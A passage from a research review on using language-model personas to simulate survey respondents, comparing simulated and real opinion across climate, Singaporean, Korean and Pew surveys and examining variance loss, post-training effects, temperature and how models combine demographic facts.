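Both models are now old, and there appears to be no published repeat of the full experiment, with and without covariates, on newer ones. The closest is by Kim and colleagues, who repeated the half without covariates on six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used the survey's December 2024 data and included party and ideology in every persona. Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, was the only one of the six whose simulated respondents all said that global warming is happening.

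That result could mean that newer models are better at this task, or that party and ideology had some of the same effect as the covariates in Lee and colleagues' study. The second explanation is plausible because political labels strongly affect recent models. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated attitudes to the roles of men and women, compared with about 10% among real Americans. A model that relies so heavily on politics would probably produce many climate sceptics when given conservative personas, perhaps too many.

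Newer models have not solved the problem of answers that vary too little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, answers simulated with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, spread only about a quarter as widely as human ones. That study simulated 2,012 Singaporeans and asked about immigration and ethics, so its population and questions differ from those in the global warming experiment.

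Researchers have made similar comparisons on other subjects, with mixed results. *Belief-Sim* (2026) tests how well models predict which groups will fall for misinformation, using personas with demographics, beliefs, both or neither. Every version with beliefs did better than demographics alone. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), the best information to include varied by subject. Demographics alone worked best for some subjects, and adding a second kind of information made the predictions worse for several.

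In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with a national survey of 1,500 adults. They gave GPT-5 each person's voter turnout and an attitude as well as the usual traits. Adding this information did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result.

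## Audits of models given only demographic profiles

The global warming experiment covered one issue and two models that are now old. Later audits compare simulated and real answers on many more questions, again without giving the model information about how the person relates to the issue. Simulated answers nearly always vary less than real ones, sometimes only slightly less and sometimes so much less that they hardly vary at all.

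### Climate opinion, with politics in the profile

Kim and colleagues had six models answer 20 climate questions as each of 978 respondents to the December 2024 survey. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and the small open models Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each profile gave the person's age, race, gender, education, income, region, party and ideology, and whether they were religious. The researchers call this conditioning on demographics alone, but the profiles include party and ideology, so the audit shows only how models perform without issue covariates.

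On average, the simulated answers had 27.9% less variance than the human ones. Their variance was about half the human level on what scientists think and on when global warming will start to harm Americans. It was almost as high as the human level on whether global warming is happening, and slightly higher on regulating carbon dioxide.

These figures pool the answers of all six models. Disagreement between models adds to the pooled variance, so the figures understate how much a single model compresses the range of answers. On a question about how often people hear about global warming in the media, all of GPT-4o's simulated respondents gave the same answer, while those of Llama 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 clustered around different ones. The pooled answers had 90% of the human variance, but the average within a single model was only about 40%. Over all 20 questions, the standard deviations that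 Kim and colleagues report for each model imply that a single model loses about 43% of the variance on average. A researcher who uses one model should expect a loss closer to 43% than to 27.9%.

The audit also compared group averages. The models tended to overstate concern in less concerned groups and understate it in more concerned ones. Some of this would happen even in a perfect simulation, because survey averages for small groups are noisy. A few groups look unusually worried or unworried by chance, which a simulation can't reproduce. An important exception was that very conservative Americans are less concerned than moderates, and the models made that difference more than 40% larger.

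Most of the missing variation seems to be disagreement among people with similar profiles. After allowing for differences between questions, profile details other than party explained about 23% of the variation in human answers and 38% in simulated ones. Simulated answers varied less overall, but the amount of variation that the profile explained did not shrink with the total.

The models got the gender pattern wrong for Black Americans. In the survey, white and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same race, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted more concern among women in all three groups. This result needs to be confirmed in a larger sample, since only 105 respondents were Black. Kim and colleagues also describe their analyses as exploratory, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

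### Singaporean opinion, without politics

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used 2,012 Singaporean personas. Each listed 14 facts about a person, including age, religion, ethnicity, home language, job and self-identified social class, but left out party and ideology. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each persona.

The study compares two ways of collecting the answers. In slow sampling, the researcher asks one question or a small block of questions at a time and starts a fresh session for each. In fast sampling, a single prompt contains the whole questionnaire and the model returns all the answers together. Of the 75 papers the researchers reviewed, 66 used slow sampling and 17 used fast sampling, including eight that used both. Fast sampling took about 50 hours instead of 335 and halved the cost, to about $300.

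Eight of the 27 questions were about the effects of immigration, with the answers "disagree", "hard to say" and "agree". The other 19 were about how justifiable some act is, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, differing by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation. But the simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question, and their standard deviation was on average 24% of the human one with slow sampling and 23% with fast sampling.

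Eight of the questions were degenerate in the study's terms, because the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.00 in both modes. Seven were about benefit fraud, theft, bribery, wife-beating, violence against other people, terrorism and political violence, all of which the simulated Singaporeans judged never justifiable. On the eighth, they all agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living.

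Near-unanimity about terrorism is close to the truth, since real Singaporeans gave it an average of 1.29 out of 10. But the real average for benefit fraud was 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20, so the simulation erased much of the actual disagreement on that question. Excluding the degenerate questions raises the average share of the standard deviation retained to only about 34%, so they explain only part of the shortfall.

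Researchers had seen similar faults in ChatGPT by 2023, when they had it rate political and social groups in the role of American voters. Its average ratings were close to those of real voters, but the ratings varied too little. Many regression coefficients, which measure how answers differ with one trait when the other traits stay the same, also differed from those of real voters, and some had the opposite sign. In a related problem, the immigration opinions most closely correlated among real Singaporeans were often not the ones correlated in GPT-5.4's simulated answers.

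### The two results on one scale

The climate audit reports variance, and the Singaporean one reports standard deviation, which is the square root of variance. The 72% of the variance retained in the climate audit is equivalent to about 85% of the standard deviation, and the 24% of the standard deviation retained in the Singaporean audit is equivalent to about 6% of the variance. The 6% is approximate because it comes from squaring an average. Squaring the figure for each Singaporean question first and then averaging gives about 10%.

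Suppose 73% of real people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If a simulation kept the same majority answer and 85% of the standard deviation, about 83% of its simulated respondents would answer yes. If it kept 24% of the standard deviation, about 99% would.

The difference would also matter to a researcher who used simulated answers to decide how many real people to interview, because the sample needed to estimate an average with a given precision is proportional to the variance. If the right number were 1,000, the researcher would choose about 720 people based on the first simulation and about 58 based on the second.

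Separating the climate models shows that the gap between the two audits is not a gap between two fixed levels of quality:

| Simulation | Party and ideology in profile | Human standard deviation retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, climate | Yes | 88% |
| Mistral, climate | Yes | 80% |
| Gemma 3, climate | Yes | 77% |
| GPT-4o, climate | Yes | 72% |
| Phi-4, climate | Yes | 66% |
| Llama 3, climate | Yes | 42% |
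| GPT-5.4, Singapore, slow | No | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, Singapore, fast | No | 23% |

The climate figures are averages over the 20 questions. GPT-5's figure is somewhat too high because it sometimes answered 6 on questions with only three or four options, which adds to the spread.

### A newer model on divided questions

Both audits include many questions on which real opinion leans heavily one way. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, on questions that split the public more evenly. Their 640 simulated Koreans chose between two policies on each of eight questions. One version of the personas contained only sex, age band, education and region, with no politics at all. Five of the questions show the range of results:

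| Share preferring the first policy | Real survey | No persona | Demographics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents over higher leave benefits | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Easier housing loans over special provisions for young families | 53% | 49% | 97% |
| Adapting to climate change over the energy transition | 70% | 1% | 89% |
| Tax benefits for families over cash support | 56% | 0% | 15% |
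| Environmental penalties over voluntary efforts | 54% | 18% | 38% |

Adding demographics had no consistent effect on whether answers were nearly unanimous. On housing, GPT-6-sol's answers were evenly split without a persona and almost unanimous with one. On climate policy, adding four demographic facts changed its answers from nearly unanimous support for one policy to a large majority for the other.

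Across all eight questions, the demographics-only personas' answers differed from the survey results by an average of 30 points. An even split between the two policies on every question would have differed by about nine. The comparison is not exact, because the real respondents ranked several options and the researchers converted those rankings into shares for two. But when Jang and colleagues gave the original questionnaire to personas that also had life stories, the average gap was still 31 points.

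On the question about family support, more than half of respondents in every sex, age and marital-status group the survey reports preferred tax benefits to cash. A model that had learned those shares and always gave the most likely answer would almost always have chosen tax benefits. GPT-6-sol's personas favoured cash by 85% to 15%, so the model must have either misjudged Korean opinion on this question or answered from some preference of its own.

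Answers also varied far too little within groups. On three questions in their original form, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region, even when their life stories differed, picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time. Two real respondents from the same group did so 4% to 8% of the time.

### What could produce so wide a range

One possible explanation is that the climate profiles included political facts, while the Singaporean profiles did not. Such facts give a model a basis for varying its answers on a partisan issue. The 2023 ChatGPT simulations offer some support for this explanation. Removing party and ideology from their personas greatly increased the errors in ratings of parties and ideological groups, but made little difference to most ratings of racial and religious groups.

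Political facts in a profile are not enough to preserve the spread of human answers. Llama 3 had the same profiles as GPT-5 but retained less than half as much of the human standard deviation. Llama 3 also made conservatives too concerned about the climate, while GPT-5 made them not concerned enough. Some models may hardly respond to profiles. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two open chat models on American data from the World Values Survey. Adding a persona barely changed the results for most questions and brought no clear overall improvement.

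Models can also fail in ways that a measure of spread does not detect. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole respondents, each described by answers to 100 questions. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the public as well as another human sample would.

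All six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, worse than a program that draws each answer independently according to the share of real people who gave it. This test was easier than one using demographics alone, because the prompts included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers, and some profiles included party or ideology. The reverse comparison, which measured how far simulated people were from the nearest real one, revealed different kinds of failure. On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.72, which means that its respondents stayed close to typical people and left others out. On the American National Election Studies, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 1.21. Some of its respondents had combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample, which can make a simulation more varied without making it more realistic.

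The type of question also affects how much of the real variation in opinion a model reproduces, even when people are equally divided. Real Singaporeans disagreed about the death penalty as much as about homosexuality, with a standard deviation of 2.99 on both. GPT-5.4 retained about 70% of that spread for homosexuality and 21% for the death penalty. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* suggests that the model recognises homosexuality as "Singapore's one live moral cleavage". Alternatively, details in the profiles, such as religion and age, may predict views on homosexuality better than views on the death penalty, which would have led the model to vary its answers more from person to person.

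On some questions, models seem able to produce only one opinion. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave three models demographic profiles and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. They also had the models write claims that a person with each demographic trait might make. On half the questions, the claims all supported the same side whatever the trait. For example, they always favoured giving governments the right to keep people under video surveillance in public.

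Sampling temperature explains less of these results than one might expect. Kim and colleagues set it to 0 for every model except GPT-5, which allows only 1, so temperature may account for part of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o. But the Singaporean simulation also used a temperature of 1, and its answers were the least varied of all. A temperature of 1 produces variety only if the model gives several answers a real chance, and GPT-5.4 evidently did not on the degenerate questions. Raising GPT-6-sol's temperature from 0 to 1 left its average gap from the Korean survey at 31 points.

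None of these comparisons isolates how adding politics to the profile affects a current model, because the audits also differ in country, questions and model. Running GPT-5.4 on the 20 climate questions, with and without party and ideology in the profile, would test this directly.

### Unanimous questions and compressed samples

Near-unanimity has been found only on some questions. In Singapore, these are the eight degenerate questions and at least two more, on whether immigrants fill important jobs and whether tax evasion is justifiable. With slow sampling, the simulated standard deviations on these two were 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.87 and 1.34 among real people. On the other questions, the loss of variation ranges from severe to much milder, with homosexuality at the mild end. Given demographics alone, GPT-6-sol put at least 95% of its simulated Koreans on one side of three of eight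 questions, but only 62% on one side of the most divided question.

In the American climate audit, near-unanimity was mostly limited to a few combinations of model and question. Llama 3 gave almost all simulated respondents the same answer on whether global warming is happening and on what causes it, while GPT-5 gave varied answers to both questions. The GPT-5 result is the best evidence that profiles without issue covariates can produce a divided public on climate change, but those profiles included party and ideology. In the Singapore and Korea audits, where profiles contained no explicit political facts, recent OpenAI models still gave nearly unanimous answers to several questions.

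## How the answer is drawn: role-play, direct estimates and post-training

A simulated public may be nearly unanimous because the model has learned roughly how opinion divides but gives every persona the most likely answer. If so, the same model should do much better when researchers ask it directly what share of people would give each answer. Several teams have compared the two methods, and asking directly usually works better, although the estimates are still well off.

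### Three ways to get an answer

Researchers can have the model answer as one person at a time (emulation) or ask it directly what share of a group would choose each option (estimation). A third method uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word before it answers. If the options are labelled A to D, the researcher can read the probabilities of the four letters and treat them as the distribution of opinion.

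Emulation loses minority answers when the model always gives each persona's most likely answer. Researchers must also sort free-text answers into the survey's categories. Grief-Albert and colleagues used another language model for this, and its classifications matched a human annotator's 74% of the time.

Estimation avoids both problems but produces no individual respondents, so a researcher can't check whether the people who worry about their bills are also the ones who want higher taxes. A model may also produce a good estimate partly by recalling published results. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) point out in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that Pew's results are public and that models have plausibly seen them in training.

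The probabilities a model assigns to answer letters can reflect an option's position as well as its content. When Grief-Albert and colleagues used these probabilities from base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than a smaller one. Its error was almost as large as if every option had been given the same probability. They suspect position bias, and used free-text answers in their main experiment to avoid it.

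### One model, asked both ways

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared emulation with estimation on 100 Pew questions, each with a five-point answer scale. For emulation, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, each with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. For estimation, it gave the distribution of answers for the whole population in a single reply, without personas.

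The emulated answers differed from the survey by an average total variation distance of 46%, compared with 22% for the stated distributions. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help.

To see how much a single persona's answers vary, the researchers also asked five personas 20 of the questions 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, and one answer made up more than 90% of the replies in 80 of them. The temperature was 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model assigned almost all of its probability to one answer in these pairs.

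The same thing happened in a task that required no knowledge of public opinion. Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right proportions. They also asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it picked 42 in 78% of calls. Five other models, including GPT-5.4, also picked certain numbers disproportionately often.

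These results are good evidence for the first candidate cause, but they don't show that it is the only one. If GPT-4o had accurate information and lost it only when playing individuals, its stated distributions would be close to the survey, but their error was 22%. On the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, their error was 34%, still lower than emulation's 49%.

### Base and post-trained models

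GPT-4o is post-trained, meaning that it first learned to predict text and was then trained to act as an assistant. A base model has had only the first kind of training. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so testing whether post-training causes the problem requires open models that come in both versions.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three such pairs, one for Qwen3-14B and two for different sizes of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. They used 59 questions about the economy, each with four options, from a Pew survey of September 2019. Each model answered under seven conditions, one with no description of the respondent and six with a single trait (Democrat, Republican, very liberal, very conservative, Protestant or upper-income).

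For emulation, a base model continued the transcript of an interview in which the participant had already said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." A post-trained model was instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model produced 100 answers per question in its own words, without seeing the four answer options. For estimation, the models gave a percentage for each option.

The larger Olmo pair, with 32 billion parameters, shows the pattern. The errors are averages over the seven conditions, and lower is better.

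| Olmo 3, 32B | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base, emulation | 27.4% | 0.44 |
| Post-trained, emulation | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| Base, estimation | 22.3% | 0.46 |
| Post-trained, estimation | 18.5% | 0.35 |
| Flat distribution | 27.1% | 0.58 |

In emulation, the post-trained model did worse than a flat distribution on both measures. The base model did much better than its post-trained version, but it beat the flat distribution only in Wasserstein distance, because its misplaced answers tended to land near the right options. In total variation distance, it was no better than the flat distribution. All three base models beat their post-trained versions at emulation in every condition. Post-trained models were generally better at estimation, although the smaller Olmo pair was about even. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had the lowest error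 of all, at 14.2%.

A researcher who needs only population totals should therefore ask a post-trained model for them. The case for base models is strongest when the researcher needs individual answers that vary the way people's answers do, and even then the totals may be poor.

The post-trained models also gave less varied answers, even though the researchers had set their temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers to the same question as the share of their distinct two-word sequences that appeared in both. The average overlap was 2% for the base version of the larger Olmo model and 16% for the post-trained version. Across the three pairs of models, the overlap was 8 to 14 times as high after post-training.

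The base models understated the differences between groups, and the post-trained models exaggerated them. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the answers of each pair of the six described groups and compared it with the distance between the real groups. In the base models, the simulated groups were on average about 70% as far apart as the real ones. In the post-trained models, they were about twice as far apart. The base models also better reproduced which groups were far apart and which were close. Four of the six groups are political, so the result mostly concerns party and ideology and provides little evidence about race, sex or age.

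### What post-training changes

The two versions of each model received different prompts in this experiment, so training was not the only difference between them. Jang, Kim and Lee kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and its post-trained version and added varying amounts of it to the base model. They then asked for random answers with stated probabilities, as in the 70/30 task. Qwen2.5's answers were on average 20% away from the requested distributions with none of the difference added, 46% away with all of it, and 52% away with 125% of it. A version of the base model trained further on computer code, without instruction training, showed no such decline in accuracy.

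Post-training usually has several stages. The first is supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies. Later stages may train it to prefer the better of two replies, or reward it for answers that a program can check. Jang, Kim and Lee found that the error in an older Olmo model grew at every stage, from 24% to 32%, then 41%, then 44%.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that almost all the loss of spread in the answers came in the first stage of post-training, supervised instruction tuning. The study used World Values Survey questions from 12 countries, and its personas included values and religion as well as demographics. Answers from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B were too spread out, with 1.22 times the human standard deviation. After supervised instruction tuning, the figure was 0.59, and the later stages left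 it at about 0.6. Accuracy for individuals rose by less than one percentage point.

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of variety. The first draws on a theory that post-training narrows the many characters a base model can imitate to one, the helpful assistant. On this theory, a post-trained model answering as a Republican is an assistant playing a Republican, so all its simulated people share the assistant's outlook. The model is good at estimation because a helpful assistant answers factual questions as well as it can. The second explanation is that post-training makes a model's output less random, whatever character it is playing.

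The doubled group differences may look like evidence for the first explanation, since an actor might exaggerate a part. But less randomness can produce them too. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. If a model squares the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing and rescales them, the shares become 69% and 31%, and the gap nearly doubles from 20 points to 38. (If both groups lean the same way, the gap can shrink instead.)

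Other results are hard to fit to either explanation alone. GPT-4o's failure on the 70/30 task involved no persona, so playing a character can't be the whole problem. Reduced randomness alone doesn't seem to explain Ziaei's result. The models in that comparison always gave their most likely answer, and sharpening a probability distribution doesn't change which answer that is. If post-training had only sharpened the distributions, the spread across personas would have stayed the same. It halved, which suggests that post-training also changed the most likely answer for many personas. This is an inference, and the base model's different prompt format could be part of the reason.

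The amount of collapse also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares four models on three surveys before training them on survey answers. Three of the models gave answers that varied too little on all three surveys, most severely on the World Values Survey. The fourth model's answers had close to the right amount of variety.

### Why a higher temperature does not help much

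Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy for a model that repeats itself. It works by shrinking the gaps between the model's scores for the possible answers. If the top two scores differ by g, the odds in favour of the top answer are

> e^(g/T) to 1

where T is the temperature. When Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time, g was 14.75, which makes the odds about 2.5 million to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, they are still about 1,600 to 1. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17. The instruction itself had made matters worse, since without it the gap was only 6.5.

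A temperature of 17 would distort the results for other questions. On a question with a gap of 2, the model would choose its top answer 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 but only 53% of the time at 17. At very high temperatures, the simulated public splits almost evenly among the answers, whatever real people think.

Changing the temperature within the usual range has a small effect. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 for two models trained further on survey answers. In the model with less varied answers, 3.7% of the answers changed, and their standard deviation rose from 50% to 51% of the human figure. Jang, Kim and Lee found that a temperature of 1.5 brought GPT-4o's persona answers about 1.5 percentage points closer to Pew's results on 20 questions.

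### Correct and approved answers

When a model almost always gives the same answer, that answer may not be the one most people would choose. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because GPT-3.5 answered a central question almost the same way every time. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model seemed to answer questions of opinion as if they had a right answer.

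In one question, Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. It answered no every time, while 83% of people in a large international replication did. When the researchers added random demographics to the prompt, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, all 982 answers were still no. Demographics alone also failed to produce dissenters from a majority view in the global warming experiment.

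When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options for nine of the "correct answers", three of the answers changed. In one case, GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order and as strongly liberal in 99.3% with the order reversed, because it was choosing the last option. Near-unanimity on a single version of a question is therefore weak evidence that a model has any view on the subject.

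Another possible influence is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people approve of. Human respondents do this too, so it distorts the results only if a model does it more than they do. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* measures this excess in three post-trained models, using personas that included party and ideology. Five annotators looked for the most socially approved answer to each of ten questions from the American National Election Studies, and agreed that nine had one. All three models leaned further towards the approved answers than real respondents did, by an average of 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the largest possible excess.

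The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking the model to answer as the respondent, worked best. It reduced the average size of the gap by about a fifth in GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller of two Llama models, but did not help the larger Llama model. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to be sincere and promising that nobody would judge its answers increased the gap by about a third, and telling it to be rational increased it by about a fifth. Reversing the wording of questions gave unstable results.

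Asking about "this respondent" may work because it moves the task from role-play towards estimation. The researchers also suggest that this wording might make the model less inclined to agree with the user, or less likely to treat the question as a test of its own attitudes. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to approval. On all nine questions, left-leaning Americans chose the approved answer more often, so a model with a left-leaning default would produce much the same result. Two questions, on drug addiction and on men's and women's roles, provide a cleaner test because they divided left and right only weakly. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 0.30 on the first and slightly below zero on the second. The study included no base models, so it leaves open whether post-training creates the tendency.

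### A study that found too much variety

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared simulated and real opinion in demographic groups across 15 Pew surveys and found that the simulated answers were more spread out than the real ones, which looks like the opposite of near-unanimity.

They measured spread by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers are flat. With p for the share choosing each option, it is

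> H = −Σ p ln p

in units called nats. The simulated distributions had 0.18 nats more entropy than the real ones when the description contained one fact, 0.21 with two and 0.23 with three. For a sense of scale, if a real group divides 70%, 25% and 5% over three options, a simulation that gives 55%, 33% and 12% has about 0.20 nats too much.

The study covers eight models, but these figures come from GPT-4o-mini alone. About half of the excess comes from the option to refuse to answer. GPT-4o-mini put 5.1% of people down as refusing, compared with 0.7% in the real surveys. Leaving refusals out reduces the excess to between 0.09 and 0.13 nats.

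The rest probably reflects how the researchers prompted the model. They told it to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people with a given profile over the answer options and return the counts. The model was therefore estimating a distribution, not answering as any of those people. The climate, Singaporean and Korean audits that found too little variety had models answer as individuals.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also tried the other two methods on some of their models, and report that answers from one simulated person at a time and letter probabilities were both more concentrated than the counts. This is the most direct evidence that the method matters, but it doesn't show by how much. They had only about ten simulated people for each group and question, and small samples tend to look more concentrated than the distribution they come from. By the correction they apply to small groups of real people,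 ten answers to a four-option question would have about 0.15 nats too little entropy even if the model sampled perfectly. That is as large as the excess they found without refusals.

A model's uncertainty is also a reason to expect its estimates to be too spread out. Suppose a model can't tell whether a group divides 90/10 or 50/50. If it reports the midpoint, 70/30, its answer has an entropy of 0.61 nats, while the average entropy of the two possibilities is 0.51. Averaging different guesses always raises entropy in this way. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call the excess "a hedge, not a caricature", which fits this explanation, but they did not test it.

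So the two findings are compatible, because a post-trained model can hedge when it estimates a group's opinions and still give the same answer repeatedly when it plays a member of that group. It is still an inference that the method of asking explains most of the apparent conflict. Confirming it would require GPT-4o-mini to answer the same Pew questions for the same groups in both ways, with hundreds of role-played answers per group instead of ten.

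## How models combine several demographic facts

When a model estimates the answers of a whole group, it doesn't have to choose one answer for each person, so the likeliest-answer rule can't explain the error that remains. That error may come from inaccurate estimates of how groups answer, or from failing to use some of the facts in the description. These two faults are hard to tell apart when a description contains several facts. If a model misestimates the opinions of Black Republicans, its estimates may be wrong for Black Americans, wrong for Republicans, or right for both but badly combined.

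Small combined groups are also where simulation could help most. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that one wave of a large American survey panel contains only about thirty Black Republicans, while a model can simulate a thousand at almost no cost.

### A group's tilt

Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave eight models descriptions of groups based on one, two or three facts, drawn from age, gender, race, income, religion, education and party. They took the real answers from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, run between 2017 and 2021. Because they had each respondent's record, they could calculate the real answers for every combination of facts with at least 20 respondents and compare, for example, simulated Black Republicans with real ones.

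They measure how far a group's answers differ from the population's, option by option. This difference is the group's tilt (their own word is "steering"):

> tilt of a group = the group's shares − the population's shares

One of their examples is a question about how much people worry about paying their bills:

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 34% | 40% | 26% |
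| Incomes of $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Tilt, in percentage points | −22 | +3 | +19 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the three changes, ignoring their signs, so 22% of high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

GPT-4o-mini shifted the answers of its simulated high earners by 55%, which was roughly the right direction but two and a half times too far. It made the opposite mistake on a question about worry over jobs, where it gave Hispanic Americans exactly the same distribution of answers as the average American, although real Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 23%. Each description given to the model contained only one demographic fact, so neither mistake can come from a failure to combine facts.

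The models also weighted the facts poorly. Among real Americans, religion produced the largest tilts in most of the surveys, and race produced the largest in those on crime and the economy. GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the average tilt for gender, from 3.9% to 7.4%, and overstated the tilt for party too. Its average tilts for race and religion were about the right size, so they were hardly larger than its tilt for gender. Even when the average size is right, a tilt can point the wrong way on particular questions.

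### Adding two tilts

The simplest way to combine two facts is to add their tilts. Suppose people with a particular level of education have a tilt of +10, −2 and −8 points on the question about bills. If tilts add, high earners with that education should answer 22%, 41% and 37%. A model that ignored education would predict the same answers for them as for all high earners, 12%, 43% and 45%.

Researchers can't test a real model just by checking whether its answer for the pair is right. If it has the wrong tilt for each fact, it will get the pair wrong even if it adds perfectly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore look at the errors. A model tends to make a characteristic mistake about each group, and if it uses both facts, both mistakes should show up in its answer for the pair. With invented figures, for a model that has the national shares right:

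| Error, in percentage points | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Republicans | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| Both errors added | −10 | +8 | +2 |
| The model's error for high-earning Republicans | −9 | +1 | +8 |

The last row looks much more like the high earners' error than like the sum. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of errors have the same pattern, whatever their size, and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The last row has a similarity of 0.99 with the high earners' error and 0.73 with the sum, so the model seems to have answered as if it had read only about income.

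Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran this comparison for every pair of facts and every question. The error with both facts was closer to one fact's error alone than to the sum of the two separate errors in 78.4% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, and in 75% to 81% of cases across all eight models.

### What 78% means

A model that always added the two errors would still not score zero on this test. The test compares the sum with whichever single error is closer, and choosing that error after seeing the result gives the single errors an advantage. The errors for two facts also often have similar patterns, and then random variation between runs decides the outcome.

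To find out how large these effects are, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's own errors and its own run-to-run variation. When they made the pair's error by adding the two single errors, one fact alone still matched better 40.3% of the time. When they made it from one fact's error only, the figure was 84.3%. On a scale where 0 is true addition and 1 is the use of a single fact, GPT-4o-mini's score is

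> (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

The eight scores range from 0.83 to 0.95 when calculated with each model's own run-to-run variation. A score near 1 can mean that a model used only one fact or that it gave one fact most of the weight, since both produce nearly the same result.

The models were also wrong about the average American, by almost as much as they were wrong about pairs. This national error is part of the error for every group, so adding two groups' errors counts it twice, while the error for the pair contains it only once. The double counting can make the sum look more like the pair's error than it should. If tilts add both in reality and in the model, the right prediction is

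> error for A and B = error for A + error for B − national error

With this correction the scores barely change, running from 0.80 to 0.95.

Comparing tilts gives more direct evidence than comparing errors, because researchers can run the same test on real people. Among real groups with at least 100 respondents, the sum of two tilts matched the pair's tilt better than either single tilt did in 44.4% of cases. Perfectly additive groups would have reached only 49.3%, because samples of that size are noisy. On the same cases, GPT-4o-mini reached 9.3%, whereas a perfectly additive model with the same noise would have reached 29.7%.

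In real groups, the effects of demographic facts therefore come close to adding up, and the models fail at this easiest kind of combination. Additivity holds on average, with exceptions such as the reversed gender gap among Black Americans in the climate survey. It also means that real groups' answers usually move further from the population's as more facts are specified. The squared distance was 2.5 times as large with three facts as with one.

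With three facts, the sum of all three errors matched best in only 8% to 10% of cases. In the rest, the error from one fact or a pair of facts matched best. The sum would have matched best in 67% of cases if the model were truly additive, and in 7% if it used a single fact.

Changes to the prompt made little difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to take both identities into account, one fact still matched better in 79% of cases. The same instruction raised the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 80% to 83%, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 86%. Reversing the order of the facts usually didn't change which one matched better. Having models answer as one person at a time, or reading the probabilities of the answer letters, gave figures between 75% and 83%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, scored 79% and 78%, although the researchers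 tested them on only two of the 15 surveys.

### Which fact the models drop

The models were only slightly more likely than chance to keep the more informative fact, though doing so would be a sensible shortcut. They kept the fact with the larger real tilt in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance.

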